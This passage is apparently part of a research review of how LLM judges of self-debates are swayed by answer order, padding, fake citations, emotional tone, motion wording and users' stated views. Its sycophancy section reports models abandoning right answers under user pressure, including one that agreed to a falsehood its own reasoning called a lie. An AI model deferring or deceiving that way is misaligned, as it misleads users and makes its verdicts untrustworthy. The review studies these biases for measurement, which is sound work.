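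The padding and tone tests used school-level maths and science questions. GPT-4-Turbo wrote two answers to each, both meant to be correct but one less clear and coherent. One of the worse answers ends with "the pen's a dollar, dude". The position and citation tests used a broader set of 439 questions, from coding to role play. For these, the better answer was the one labelled as preferred in an existing dataset.

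The effect of a cue on a judge's accuracy depends on which answer has it. If a judge dislikes citations, putting one on the worse answer gives the judge another reason to reject that answer, so the judge's accuracy goes up. The dislike causes wrong verdicts only when the citation is on the better answer. The reverse is true for a judge that likes citations. CALM padded only the worse answer, so its test could detect a judge that rewards padding but not one that punishes it. Lukassen and colleagues therefore tried padding and citations on the better answer too.

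### Subtracting repeat noise

Some verdicts would have changed without any cue, so the researchers sent every original prompt twice. They define the excess as

excess = share of verdicts changed by the cue − share changed by repetition

Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 15 verdicts in 100 when the answers swapped places and 9 in 100 when it received the original prompt again, a difference of 6. The repeated prompt is a better baseline than the one for the legal cases, because it contains both answers and the comparison is between two single runs.

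The excess can be slightly too low because, with only two possible verdicts, a random change sometimes undoes a change that the cue caused. If the cue changes a share *q* of verdicts and chance independently changes a share *r*, the observed share of changes is *q*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *q*)*r*. Subtracting *r* leaves *q*(1 − 2*r*). For Claude Haiku 5.5, *r* is 0.09, so an excess of 6 verdicts in 100 implies a true effect of 6/0.82, or about 7 in 100.

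### What changed between 2024 and 2026

The excess from swapping the answers was 37 verdicts in 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 21 for GPT-4o, 6 each for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B, 3 each for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 1 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. All seven judges were told to ignore the order, so the prompt doesn't explain the difference.

The next table shows how the other cues changed an answer's share of the verdicts, in percentage points. A negative number means the judge chose the answer less often when the answer had the cue.

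| Judge | Padding on worse answer | Padding on better answer | Citation on worse answer | Citation on better answer | Tone on worse answer | Tone on better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +13 | +9 | +12 | +6 | +5 | −16 |
| GPT-4o | +2 | −4 | −13 | −14 | 0 | −61 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −4 | −19 | −36 | −32 | −4 | −77 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1 | −12 | −19 | −36 | −1 | −55 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −2 | −11 | −14 | −39 | −1 | −60 |
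| Qwen3.8-27B | −1 | −10 | −22 | −38 | −2 | −70 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −1 | −18 | −22 | −36 | −1 | −68 |

Padding an answer helped it when GPT-3.5 Turbo was the judge, which is the familiar verbosity bias, but hurt it with all five judges from 2026. When the better answer was padded, GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy fell from 94% to 75%. Padding the worse answer made little difference, but that answer was already losing nearly every comparison, so its results could hardly get worse. A test that padded only the worse answer would have suggested that length had little effect on these judges.

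The judges may have been partly right to penalise padding, since it added no information and the better answer was better mainly because it was clearer. The result therefore doesn't show that these judges would penalise a longer speech that makes more points.

The same problem affects the tone test. One angry rewrite begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" When the better answer had an emotional tone, the median accuracy of the 2026 judges fell from 97% to 30%. A cheerful tone lowered accuracy least, and sad, angry and fearful tones lowered it much more. But a rant is also less clear than a plain explanation, so some rewrites may have removed the better answer's only advantage. Some rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict and others changed almost none, as one would expect if some spoiled the answer more than others. Lukassen and colleagues point out that only human ratings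 of the same rewrites could settle this.

GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured answers with citations, while the other six judges favoured answers without them. The 2026 judges' median accuracy was 67% without a citation, 89% with one on the worse answer and 31% with one on the better answer. The rise to 89% came from judges tending to reject the answer with the citation, not from better judgement.

All the citations were fake, and some were absurd, such as a quotation from Nelson Mandela about the last step in a bird's departure from its nest. A judge has good reason to distrust an answer that includes such a quotation, so we can learn little from the test about genuine sources. In the vegetarianism debate that Radharapu and colleagues printed, GPT-4o repeatedly credited the winning side for its sources. Sources may help when they support a point in the argument but hurt when they seem to be there only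 for show.

### Why other studies found different biases

Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges from 2025 or earlier. Shi and colleagues wrote a different paper of the same name. The two answers in each test pair had equivalent content, so the right verdict was a tie. Each bias score is the share of verdicts for the answer with a given feature minus the share for the other answer, so it runs from −1 to 1.

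Formatting had the largest effect. Four of the five judges clearly preferred an answer with headings, bullet points and bold text to the same content in plain prose, with scores from 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o scored only 0.10. Two people who read 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while the four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The preference was strongest for maths and factual questions and weakest for creative writing, so it may be smaller than average for debate speeches.

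Llama 3.3 70B (0.44), Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.24) preferred padded answers, GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04), and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones (−0.12). All five usually chose the longer answer when the shorter one was a cut-off version of it. The 2026 judges have turned against padding, but not every model had done so by 2025.

Position scores were at most 0.04, but that test compared identical answers, for which a tie is the obvious verdict. Such a test can miss an order effect. In the 2026 paper *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, judges called every pair of identical plain answers a tie, yet order affected their verdicts when one of the two answers displayed citations. Soumik's own results on real chatbot answers also suggest an order effect. The published counts imply that GPT-4o gave different verdicts in the two orders for at least a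 sixth of the pairs, though some of those differences would come from random variation between runs.

JudgeBiasBench (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, 2026) measures the share of correct verdicts that become wrong after a cue is added. The table gives results from four of its twelve tests for some of the general-purpose models, all from 2025 or earlier.

| Judge | Length (%) | Position (%) | Citation or authority (%) | Emotional tone (%) |
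|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66 | 53 | 28 | 22 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23 | 8 | 11 | 7 |
| o4-mini | 31 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Kimi K2 | 13 | 25 | 6 | 3 |

Tone looks far less important here than in the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, but the results are compatible. Zhou and colleagues added length, citations and emotional language to the worse answer and toned them down in the better one. This method can detect a judge that favors these features, but a judge that penalizes them will seem robust. The 2026 judges also barely reacted when the worse answer had an emotional tone.

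Zhou and colleagues also don't subtract the verdict changes that would occur if the same test were run again. Across all twelve tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from correct to wrong and 291 from wrong to correct. The model's overall score of 10% counts only the changes from correct to wrong, so it overstates the net harm.

Judges can favour a longer answer even when nobody has padded it. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test, ten of twelve judges chose the longer answer more often than people did. On overall quality, judges and people were equally likely to choose the longer answer when the lengths differed by less than 25%. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, the judges chose it 9.1 percentage points more often than people did. Answers that naturally differ in length usually differ in content too, so these judges may have been overvaluing extra material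 rather than padding.

### Why place matters more in a close call

The order of the answers also mattered much more in *PRIMEAPE*, where the judges kept only 64.8% of their verdicts after a swap, than in Lukassen and colleagues' test, where the five 2026 judges kept 85% to 96%. *BayesJudge* (2026) found a strong order effect in Claude Haiku 4.5 when it compared summaries. In the 908 comparisons where its preference changed with the order, it chose whichever summary came second 794 times and whichever came first only once. Newer models may have less of this bias, but the effect also depends on how close the two texts are.

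A formula in *The Format is the Filter* (2026) shows why. Suppose a judge scores the first answer against the second on a scale from 2 (much better) to −2 (much worse). Let *q* be its preference for a particular answer and *b* its preference for whichever answer comes first. The score is *q* + *b* when the preferred answer comes first and −*q* + *b* when it comes second. Swapping the order changes the winner only if *b* is larger than *q*.

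For example, suppose *b* is 0.5. If the judge prefers the ban's speech by 1.5 points, the ban is 2 points ahead when it comes first and 1 point ahead when it comes second, so it wins both times. If the judge prefers the ban's speech by only 0.2 points, the ban leads by 0.7 when it comes first and trails by 0.3 when it comes second. The advantage of going first decides the verdict only in the closer case.

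Direct evidence for this comes from judges that read texts by people. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026), six small models compared school texts for readability and student essays for quality, with each pair shown in both orders. The essays argued for a position using a source text, which makes them somewhat like debate speeches. The table shows how often four of the judges kept their verdicts when the order was swapped. For the school texts, "close" pairs are the quarter with the smallest gaps in human ratings, and "far" pairs are the quarter with the largest. For the essays, "close" pairs have the same human grade, and "far" pairs are at least two grades apart.

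| Judge | Texts, close (%) | Texts, far (%) | Essays, close (%) | Essays, far (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66 | 96 | 62 | 84 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72 | 90 | 74 | 85 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 73 | 97 | 77 | 94 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 57 | 96 | 78 | 95 |

Some of the changes by the two GPT models could be random variation between runs, but the other two models ran without randomness, so their changes must come from the order.

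The direction of the effect changed with the task, even for the same judge. Among pairs where swapping the order changed its verdict, GPT-5.4-mini chose whichever text came first 97% of the time for the school texts and whichever came second 97% of the time for the essays. An experimenter therefore can't measure a judge's position effect on one task and subtract it from the results on another.

Lukassen and colleagues found the same pattern in typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. In most of the tests, cues reversed 30% of the verdicts the models had given with probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9.

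This helps explain why order had little effect on the 2026 judges but flip rates were high in the legal cases. The legal cases had divided human judges, so many were probably close calls for the models too. Applying this to contested questions is an inference, because neither school essays nor chatbot answers are debates about such questions. The effect also depends on how close the call is for the model rather than for people, and a question that divides the public may still be easy for a model with a firm view. The 2026 judges agreed with the dataset's preferred answer only 72% to 80% of the time in the broader question set, yet they seldom changed their verdicts after a swap.

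Part of the gap exists because the legal flip rates include repeat noise and come from trials with earlier models. Rerunning the legal cases with the 2026 judges would show how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the cases.

### Equal word limits in a self-debate

The judges in *PRIMEAPE* departed most from human preferences when one side wrote twice as much as the other. A word limit prevents such a gap. The two speeches in the vegetarianism example differed in length by less than 25%, so length alone probably didn't decide the verdict.

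But a length limit doesn't control how each side uses its words. One side may run out of arguments and pad its speech to reach the limit, and a 2026 judge may punish it for that. Or one side may need most of its words to explain an unfamiliar idea, while its opponent can rely on what everybody knows. The limit then affects the merits of the two speeches as well as their length.

It also doesn't equalise tone, formatting or sources. Having one model write both sides should reduce these differences, but Carro and colleagues' comparison of speeches for and against a model's own belief suggests that it may not remove them. In the car-ban debate, a model might write angrily about traffic deaths and calmly about parking.

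The experimenter could have another instance rewrite both speeches in plain prose with the same tone, then check that no argument has been lost. To measure a cue's effect instead of removing it, the experimenter should add the cue to each side in turn and see how that side's share of wins changes. The experimenter can't use accuracy as the measure because neither side of a contested question is known to be better. If an angry tone lowers the share of wins by 20 points both for the side supporting a ban and for the side opposing it, the judge penalizes anger on either side.

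### Judging in both orders

Judging every pair of speeches in both orders keeps a position effect from favouring either side in the total. In the formula above, subtracting the first-placed answer's lead in the second order from the first-placed answer's lead in the first order cancels *b*, and half the result is *q*. This works only if the two preferences add up and the scale is long enough to record them.

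When the judge gives only win-or-lose verdicts, averaging over both orders hides some of its preference. Suppose it decides half of the pairs by place alone and the other half on content, and the ban wins 80% of the second half. The ban's average over both orders is then 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 80% = 65%. Awuni and colleagues describe this weakening in their comparisons. Keeping only the pairs with the same winner in both orders would avoid it, but the judge is firmest on those pairs, so they may not represent the rest.

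Another common rule is to call a tie whenever the two orders produce different verdicts. Soumik tried it on a benchmark where one answer is clearly better and the other is only superficially attractive. Accuracy fell for all five judges, by 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, because the rule turned some correct verdicts into ties. In a self-debate, such a tie means only that the verdict depended on the order or on chance, not that the judge rated the two sides equally good.

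Adding a debate about the verdict is unlikely to make the judge more consistent. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a critic challenge a judge's decision before the judge gave its final verdict. With GPT-4o-mini in both roles, the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped fell from 79% to 67% after one round on one benchmark. The share that stayed the same when an answer was padded fell from 72% to 64%. The critic was encouraged to disagree, and random variation between runs may account for some of the drop, but there was no sign that more argument helped.

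Judging a debate in both orders works only if the debate is simultaneous. In a sequential debate, the side that spoke last keeps the advantage of having the last word even when the speeches are swapped.

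## The same question put in opposite wordings

The question's wording can also favour a side, and swapping the two speeches doesn't change the wording. Suppose the motion in the car debate is "The city should ban cars from its centre", and the experimenter changes it to "The city should keep cars in its centre". The side that wants a ban supports the first motion but opposes the second. If the judge tends to favour the proposition, the side that supports the motion, the ban will win less often under the second wording.

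The wording may also affect the burden of proof, which determines who loses if neither side makes a convincing case. A judge might expect the side that wants a change to show that the change is worthwhile. That side is not always the proposition, because under the second motion the side arguing for the ban is the opposition. Finally, the motion can describe the same facts in more or less flattering words, such as "a car-free centre" or "a centre closed to drivers".

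### Agreeing with "should" and "should not"

The most direct evidence on the first of these comes from *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), which tested 16 models, from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 14 moral dilemmas without debate. Each prompt gave a dilemma and a proposal, such as "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store", and asked the model to answer "agree" or "disagree" and then explain why. The researchers ran each prompt 30 times.

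Negation makes a good test of consistency because the facts stay the same and logic connects the two answers. A consistent model that agrees that the man should rob the store must disagree that he should not. It can also disagree with both proposals, if it thinks the robbery is allowed but not required. Its two rates of agreement therefore add up to at most 100%, and to exactly 100% if it always takes a side.

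Elkins and Chun counted disagreement with "should not" as endorsement of the action. By that count, endorsement by the four smallest open models rose from 24% under "should" to 77% under "should not". But the models mostly disagreed with both proposals, so the rise doesn't mean that the negative wording persuaded them to favor the action. The table gives the published figures converted back into rates of agreement.

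| Models | "Should", all dilemmas (%) | "Should not", all dilemmas (%) | "He should rob the store" (%) | "He should not rob the store" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 24 | 23 | 52 | 0 |
| Eight US commercial models | 25 | 66 | 40 | 2 |
| Four Chinese models | 37 | 79 | 25 | 59 |

Across all the dilemmas, the US models' two rates add up to 91%, close to the 100% that consistent answers would give. The Chinese models' rates add up to 116%, so they must sometimes have agreed with both proposals. Larger errors on individual dilemmas partly cancel out in these averages. On the medical dilemmas, the commercial models agreed with "should" 41% of the time and with "should not" 93% of the time, for a total of 134%. On the robbery dilemma, the US models' total was 42%.

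In the robbery dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The US models almost never agreed that he should not rob it. Yet they agreed practically every time with a longer proposal that he should not save his daughter if it meant robbing the store, which is hard to reconcile with their responses to the first wording.

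More likely, some models misunderstood the answer format. The prompt didn't specify what "disagree" referred to, so a model that judged the robbery wrong might have written "disagree" under either wording. A judge that made this mistake would still give the win to the wrong side, even though its view of the robbery hadn't changed.

The models' explanations support this reading. Two people coded 198 replies and found that 39 of the 102 the automatic count had classed as endorsements didn't endorse the action. In 25 of those 39, the reasoning opposed it. From this coding, Elkins and Chun estimate genuine support at 34% under "should" and 26% under "should not", whereas the automatic count, averaged over the 16 models, rises from about 28% to 42%. The human estimates are rough, because the coded sample included only nine counted endorsements under the plain "should" wording, but they don't suggest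 that negation made the models more supportive.

Only one of the 198 replies described the action as permissible but not required, so that view probably explains few of the double disagreements. Another 12 were uncertain and 11 were refusals or invalid, which a choice between "agree" and "disagree" can't show.

### Differences between models and topics

Elkins and Chun compared models by subtracting each model's lowest endorsement rate across four wordings from its highest. Two of the wordings were longer proposals that also mentioned the goal, such as saving the daughter, so the gap reflects more than the effect of negation. It was 0.18 for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, 0.37 for GPT-5.2, 0.42 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.71 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 1B had the largest gaps, at 0.86.

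Chance alone would produce some gap between the highest and lowest of four rates. Subtracting that expected gap lowers Gemini's figure to 0.07 but lowers most others by 0.05 or less. Reasoning seemed to help, as Grok 4.1 scored 0.47 without it and 0.20 with it.

The average gap was 0.65 for financial dilemmas, 0.63 for business and military ones, 0.45 for legal ones, and between 0.36 and 0.38 for medicine, education and science. Each topic had only two dilemmas, so these differences may reflect the particular stories.

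### Whether models lean towards yes or no

People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, a tendency called acquiescence bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models for it by asking them to classify legal texts, using five phrasings. The neutral phrasing offered two options, such as "valid" or "void". The other four named only the first option and asked for a yes or no: "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?", "Don't you agree…?" and "Do you disagree…?"

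The table shows the results for the 3,394 English questions, converted to percentages.

| Model | Chose first option | Yes to "Is…?" | Yes to "Do you agree…?" | Yes to "Don't you agree…?" | Yes to "Do you disagree…?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 59 | 67 | 75 | 59 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80 | 38 | 42 | 49 | 78 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88 | 71 | 75 | 80 | 53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52 | 37 | 38 | 42 | 92 |
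| GPT-4o | 63 | 37 | 42 | 47 | 57 |

Braun concludes that in English the models lean towards "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. The first three yes-or-no phrasings fit this, since the models said "yes" less often than they had chosen the first option in the neutral question. Some of that drop could have occurred because the yes-or-no phrasings removed a preference for whichever option was listed first.

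Answering "no" to the "disagree" question means that the clause is valid, so the number of "no" answers should be compared with the number of times the model chose the first option, "valid", under the neutral phrasing. Braun instead compares it with the number of times the model chose the second option, "void". GPT-4o chose "valid" 2,129 times but answered "no" to the "disagree" question only 1,476 times. All five models answered "no" less often than they chose "valid".

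The "agree" and "disagree" questions also form a pair, and a consistent model's "yes" rates for the two should add up to 100%. GPT-4o's total is 98%, but the other four models' totals are between 120% and 130%, so on this pair they lean towards "yes". Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish. The evidence for a general preference for "no" is therefore weak.

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared how models and people respond to moral dilemmas. The models other than GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so reversing the wording of a question could change their decision. The study found no such tendency in people.

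*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) helps explain why the direction varies. A model that answers "yes" to "Do you approve?" chooses the word "yes", often picks the option listed first, and affirms the claim in the question. Huang separated these effects by asking ten leading models whether they approved or opposed, varying the order of the options, and replacing "yes" and "no" with labels such as A and B.

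Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 91 percentage points less likely to choose a course of action when choosing it meant saying "yes" and "yes" came first. Huang attributes 70 points to the yes-or-no answer and 21 to the order. When neutral labels replaced "yes" and "no", the model showed almost no preference for affirming or rejecting the claim, so the 70 points seem to come from the words themselves.

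GPT-5.6 Luna showed almost the opposite pattern. With "yes" and "no", the difference was only 8 points and could have been due to chance. With neutral labels, the model was 42 points more likely to choose a course of action when choosing it meant affirming the claim. A bias against the word "yes" had presumably cancelled out most of this preference. At higher reasoning effort, the 42-point difference fell to 22.

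Of these biases, a preference for affirming the claim is the most similar to favouring the proposition in a debate. Huang's yes-or-no biases, like the position effect, were largest when a model was nearly undecided, so they could matter most in close debates. But the models Huang tested read no speeches, and a judge comparing two full arguments might be less influenced by the wording of the question.

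Letting the judge state its decision in its own words avoids the problem of "yes" and "no". When Huang did this, a second model read each answer and recorded which course it favoured. Two families of models agreed on 99.3% of these readings, and the decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with separate numerical ratings. Ties may be harder to record. In Elkins and Chun's audit, GPT-4o-mini was good at telling support from opposition but never labelled a reply as uncertain or a refusal.

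### The same facts described differently

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, tested the effect of descriptive wording. They rewrote moral, medical and legal dilemmas, as well as conflicts between people's roles, aiming to keep the facts the same. One kind of rewrite emphasised a value that favoured the option the model had first rejected. Another described the rejected option's consequences as immediate and the other option's as long-term. The third used more vivid language for the rejected option.

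The table gives the percentage of decisions that changed, with the percentage that changed after an ordinary paraphrase in brackets.

| Emphasis | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 39.9 (18.0) | 36.3 (21.4) | 47.2 (21.5) |
| Time | 30.2 (23.3) | 23.0 (15.9) | 37.9 (19.8) |
| Vividness | 17.4 (18.5) | 8.6 (11.3) | 14.0 (14.0) |

Vivid language changed no more decisions than a paraphrase did, while emphasising a value changed about twice as many. These results come from small, old models, but GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite were also most sensitive to values and least to vividness.

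The researchers' remedy, VALIGN, instructs the model to rely on core values and changes its internal activations. It pushes them towards a direction associated with the model's stated values and removes directions associated with time and vividness. Across the three kinds of rewrite, VALIGN lowered the average share of changed decisions from 28.6% to 13.2% for Llama, from 21.9% to 18.2% for Mistral and from 32.3% to 21.1% for Qwen.

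Changing activations requires access to a model's internals, but a general instruction about values in the system prompt achieved part of the reduction by itself, lowering the rates to 20.8%, 21.0% and 22.0%. Asking the models to be objective instead raised the rates to between 51% and 53%, about what we would expect if the new answers were unrelated to the old ones. Hwang and colleagues found that such prompts often changed the models' answers in general, so the increase may not mean greater sensitivity to wording.

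A model can also answer consistently and still be wrong. On role conflicts with a correct answer, VALIGN lowered Llama's accuracy by 5 to 14 percentage points compared with the rewritten questions alone, and Mistral's by 19 points when the rewrite emphasised values. Qwen's accuracy rose by up to 16.5 points. An experimenter who used VALIGN on a judge would need to check that it hadn't introduced a new bias.

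### When a new wording changes the question

A model that changes its answer may be responding correctly to a different question. One of Hwang and colleagues' examples concerns spending public money on a community's "immediate needs", which the rewrite changes to "enduring needs". Someone could reasonably support one policy and not the other, yet the rewrite received full marks in the automated quality check.

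The two motions about cars have a similar problem, because a judge who wants to allow only buses and deliveries might reject both a ban on cars and a motion to keep them. Adding "not" to the original motion would reverse it more exactly, although a judge who thinks the action is optional could still reject both "should" and "should not".

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that four models' judgments of everyday dilemmas were fairly stable after minor edits, but much less so when the point of view changed. Those changes in judgment may also be justified, since a judge may have good reason to trust a person's account of their own behaviour less than an outsider's.

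A change of meaning doesn't explain every framing effect, because wording also leads models into errors on questions with known correct answers. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) used simple comparisons of numbers, where the correct answer is "more", "less" or "equal", and found that the wording of the question pushed models towards particular errors. *FramingQA* (2026) asked questions that named either the correct answer or a wrong one, in plain and negated forms. Among the nine models it tested, a model could have high average accuracy but almost no consistency across the wordings.

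### The missing test of debate motions

No published study appears to have reworded a debate motion and measured the effect on the verdict. The audits of "should", "agree" and "approve" test the effect of changing which claim the question states, and *Framing Matters* tests the effect of changing how the question describes the facts. None varies the burden of proof. *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025) expects debaters to prove their claims, but this applies to both sides and doesn't settle who should win if neither succeeds.

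Some debate formats avoid making one side the proposition. The debaters in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* chose between two stances, and those in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* defended opposing statements. This doesn't make the wording neutral, because one statement may still contain a "not" or propose a change. In a sample motion from *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (2024), one side argues that developed countries should impose a fat tax and the other that they should not.

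A direct test could use the same pair of speeches and change only the motion in the judge's prompt. The speeches would have to avoid quoting the motion, and the sides would need neutral labels, because labels alone changed many of GPT-3.5's verdicts. Any change in the verdicts beyond the usual variation between repeated runs would then come from the judge's response to the motion. Running new debates under each motion would also include the motion's effect on the debaters, who might argue differently when defending a ban than when opposing a motion to keep cars.

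To test the burden of proof separately, the experimenter could keep the motion fixed and vary what the judge is told to do when in doubt. One version would tell the judge to reject the ban unless its supporters had made a convincing case, and the other would tell it to accept the ban unless its opponents had. Rewording could also help explain the opposition's advantage in Prasad and Nguyen's debates between different models. If the judges favoured whichever side opposed the motion, rewording it to propose the status quo would help the side that wants change. If they favoured the status quo, the side defending it would keep its advantage under either wording.

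## A view voiced by the user compared with two arguments side by side

A user can also openly favour a side, for example by writing, "I think the city should ban cars, but argue both sides and tell me who wins." Sycophancy, a lean towards the user's view, may then influence the verdict. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) gave models the same pair of conflicting answers both in a conversation where a user challenged the model's answer and side by side for comparison.

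### The same disagreement as a rebuttal and as a comparison

The researchers drew 300 questions from each of five multiple-choice sets: CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), LogiQA (logical reading), MedMCQA (medicine), and MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro (a range of academic subjects). Eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, answered with step-by-step reasoning. For each model, the researchers collected questions that another model had answered differently and used that other answer as the challenge.

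They wanted each model's first answers to be right half the time. Six models met that target, but GPT-4.1 nano was right 40% of the time and GPT-4o mini 46%. When the first answer was wrong, the challenge was always right.

The user's rebuttal took six forms. Three were formal and gave the challenger's full reasoning, about half of it, or only its answer. Three were casual: "Are you sure? I think the answer is C", "The answer should be C", and a short objection to the step where the two lines of reasoning parted. In the side-by-side setting, the model saw the question and both answers in one prompt and had to pick the correct one. The measure is

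acceptance rate = 100 × P(final answer = challenging answer)

Kim and Khashabi also calculated it separately for right and wrong first answers. A perfect model would score 0 when its first answer was right and 100 when it was wrong. The table gives averages over the eight models.

| How the challenge appeared | Accepted overall (%) | First answer right (%) | First answer wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
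| Formal, full reasoning | 56.1 | 45.2 | 66.4 |
| Formal, half the reasoning | 43.3 | 34.3 | 51.9 |
| Formal, answer only | 24.1 | 16.4 | 31.7 |
| "Are you sure? I think…" | 53.8 | 42.5 | 64.5 |
| Short objection | 48.6 | 38.1 | 58.8 |
| "The answer should be…" | 84.5 | 75.7 | 92.9 |
| Side by side | 43.6 | 31.1 | 55.7 |

With full reasoning, the models accepted 56.1% of challenges in conversation and 43.6% when they compared the two arguments side by side. In conversation, they accepted 45% of the wrong challenges and rejected 34% of the right ones. Side by side, they accepted 31% of the wrong challenges and rejected 44% of the right ones. An unbiased judge would make both kinds of mistake equally often, so the models leaned slightly towards the user in conversation and towards their own first answer in the side-by-side comparison.

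The averages hide large differences between models.

| Model | Full reasoning from user (%) | Side by side (%) | "The answer should be…" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 36.5 | 31.7 | 83.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.2 | 26.5 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 34.4 | 28.0 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 74.6 | 66.1 | 93.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.6 | 46.1 | 71.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.0 | 56.5 | 97.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.1 | 40.6 | 93.0 |
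| Llama 4 Scout | 77.9 | 53.4 | 98.1 |

The three Llama models account for about four-fifths of the average drop. The overall difference was not significant for DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 mini, and GPT-4o mini accepted the challenge more often when the two arguments were presented side by side.

The two settings also differ in ways other than the presence of a user. The side-by-side prompt told the model to analyse both lines of reasoning before deciding, and didn't tell it that one answer was its own. With the formal rebuttals, the model only had to reply with a letter. The paper doesn't mention swapping the order of the two side-by-side answers, so the lean towards the first could be a position effect.

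Casual phrasing made the largest difference. Models accepted rebuttals like "The answer should be C" 84.5% of the time, compared with 24.1% for formal rebuttals that gave only the answer, although the casual ones contained no more information. Part of that gap may again come from the format, because the casual rebuttals didn't ask for just a letter. A flat statement of the answer can also sound like a correction from someone who has looked it up.

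Kim and Khashabi advise users who want to correct a model to present the disagreement as a comparison in a new session. On average, the side-by-side comparison had the largest gap between accepting right challenges and accepting wrong ones, at 24.6 points. But that average depends heavily on the Llama models, which accepted 93% to 98% of the casual "The answer should be C" rebuttals and so barely distinguished right ones from wrong ones. For GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 mini, the casual rebuttal produced gaps of 36, 28 and 30 points, compared with 26, 19 and 23 side by side. These models accepted the casual rebuttal more often, but they also corrected more of their mistakes.

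### When changing an answer is not sycophancy

A high acceptance rate is not a fault in itself, because a model that rejected every challenge would have kept all its wrong answers. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) use an existing distinction between regressive sycophancy, where the model abandons a right answer, and progressive sycophancy, where it abandons a wrong one. They count only the regressive kind as clearly an error.

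Comparing how often a model accepts right and wrong challenges helps separate persuasion from deference. A model that deferred to the user regardless of content would accept both equally often. In every condition, the models Kim and Khashabi tested accepted right challenges more often on average, so they weren't simply deferring.

But the gap doesn't prove that the models weighed the arguments. It was already 15 points when the challenge gave no reasons, perhaps because models are less sure of their wrong answers. Adding the full reasoning raised acceptance by about 35 points when the challenge was right and 29 points when it was wrong, so most of the increase didn't depend on whether the challenge was right.

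Some of those wrong challenges may have been well argued. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the reasoning on each side of 319 disagreements a score out of 25. On average, the challenger's reasoning scored 0.9 points higher than the challenged model's when that model changed its answer, and 2.6 points lower when it didn't.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that we should judge a model's change of answer by the evidence available at the time, not by whether the new answer is correct. A model can follow good evidence to a wrong answer, or accept an unsupported claim that happens to be true. They describe factual sycophancy as ordinary updating that gives too much weight to what the user says.

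They tested this on two GPT-5.6 models (Terra and Luna) and two Claude models (Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) by adding a false claim to questions that the models had answered correctly. The claim swayed the models whether it came from the user or from someone else, and an apparently credible source swayed them far more than the user did. Telling the model that only a factual grader, not the user, would see its answer made little difference. Approval-seeking therefore explains little of the effect on these questions.

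A low sycophancy score may show only that a model rarely changes its mind. In a mixed set, where half of the claims corrected a wrong answer, Opus 5 adopted the user's claim 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78%. When the claim came from a source described as reliable, the figures were 27% and 98%. Instructions against sycophancy also made the models respond less to reliable sources. In two small open models, disabling 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy had the same side effect. Telling a judge to resist the user may therefore also make it respond less to the speeches.

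In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user argues for a false belief for up to 25 turns. DeepSeek V4 Pro eventually agreed that traffic lights detect cars by weight, although in its reasoning that same turn it had identified agreeing as a lie. Across the three commercial models with visible reasoning, the reasoning trace still contained the correct fact in 50% to 83% of such concessions about facts. A model can mention a fact in its reasoning without relying on it, but these cases look more like deference than persuasion.

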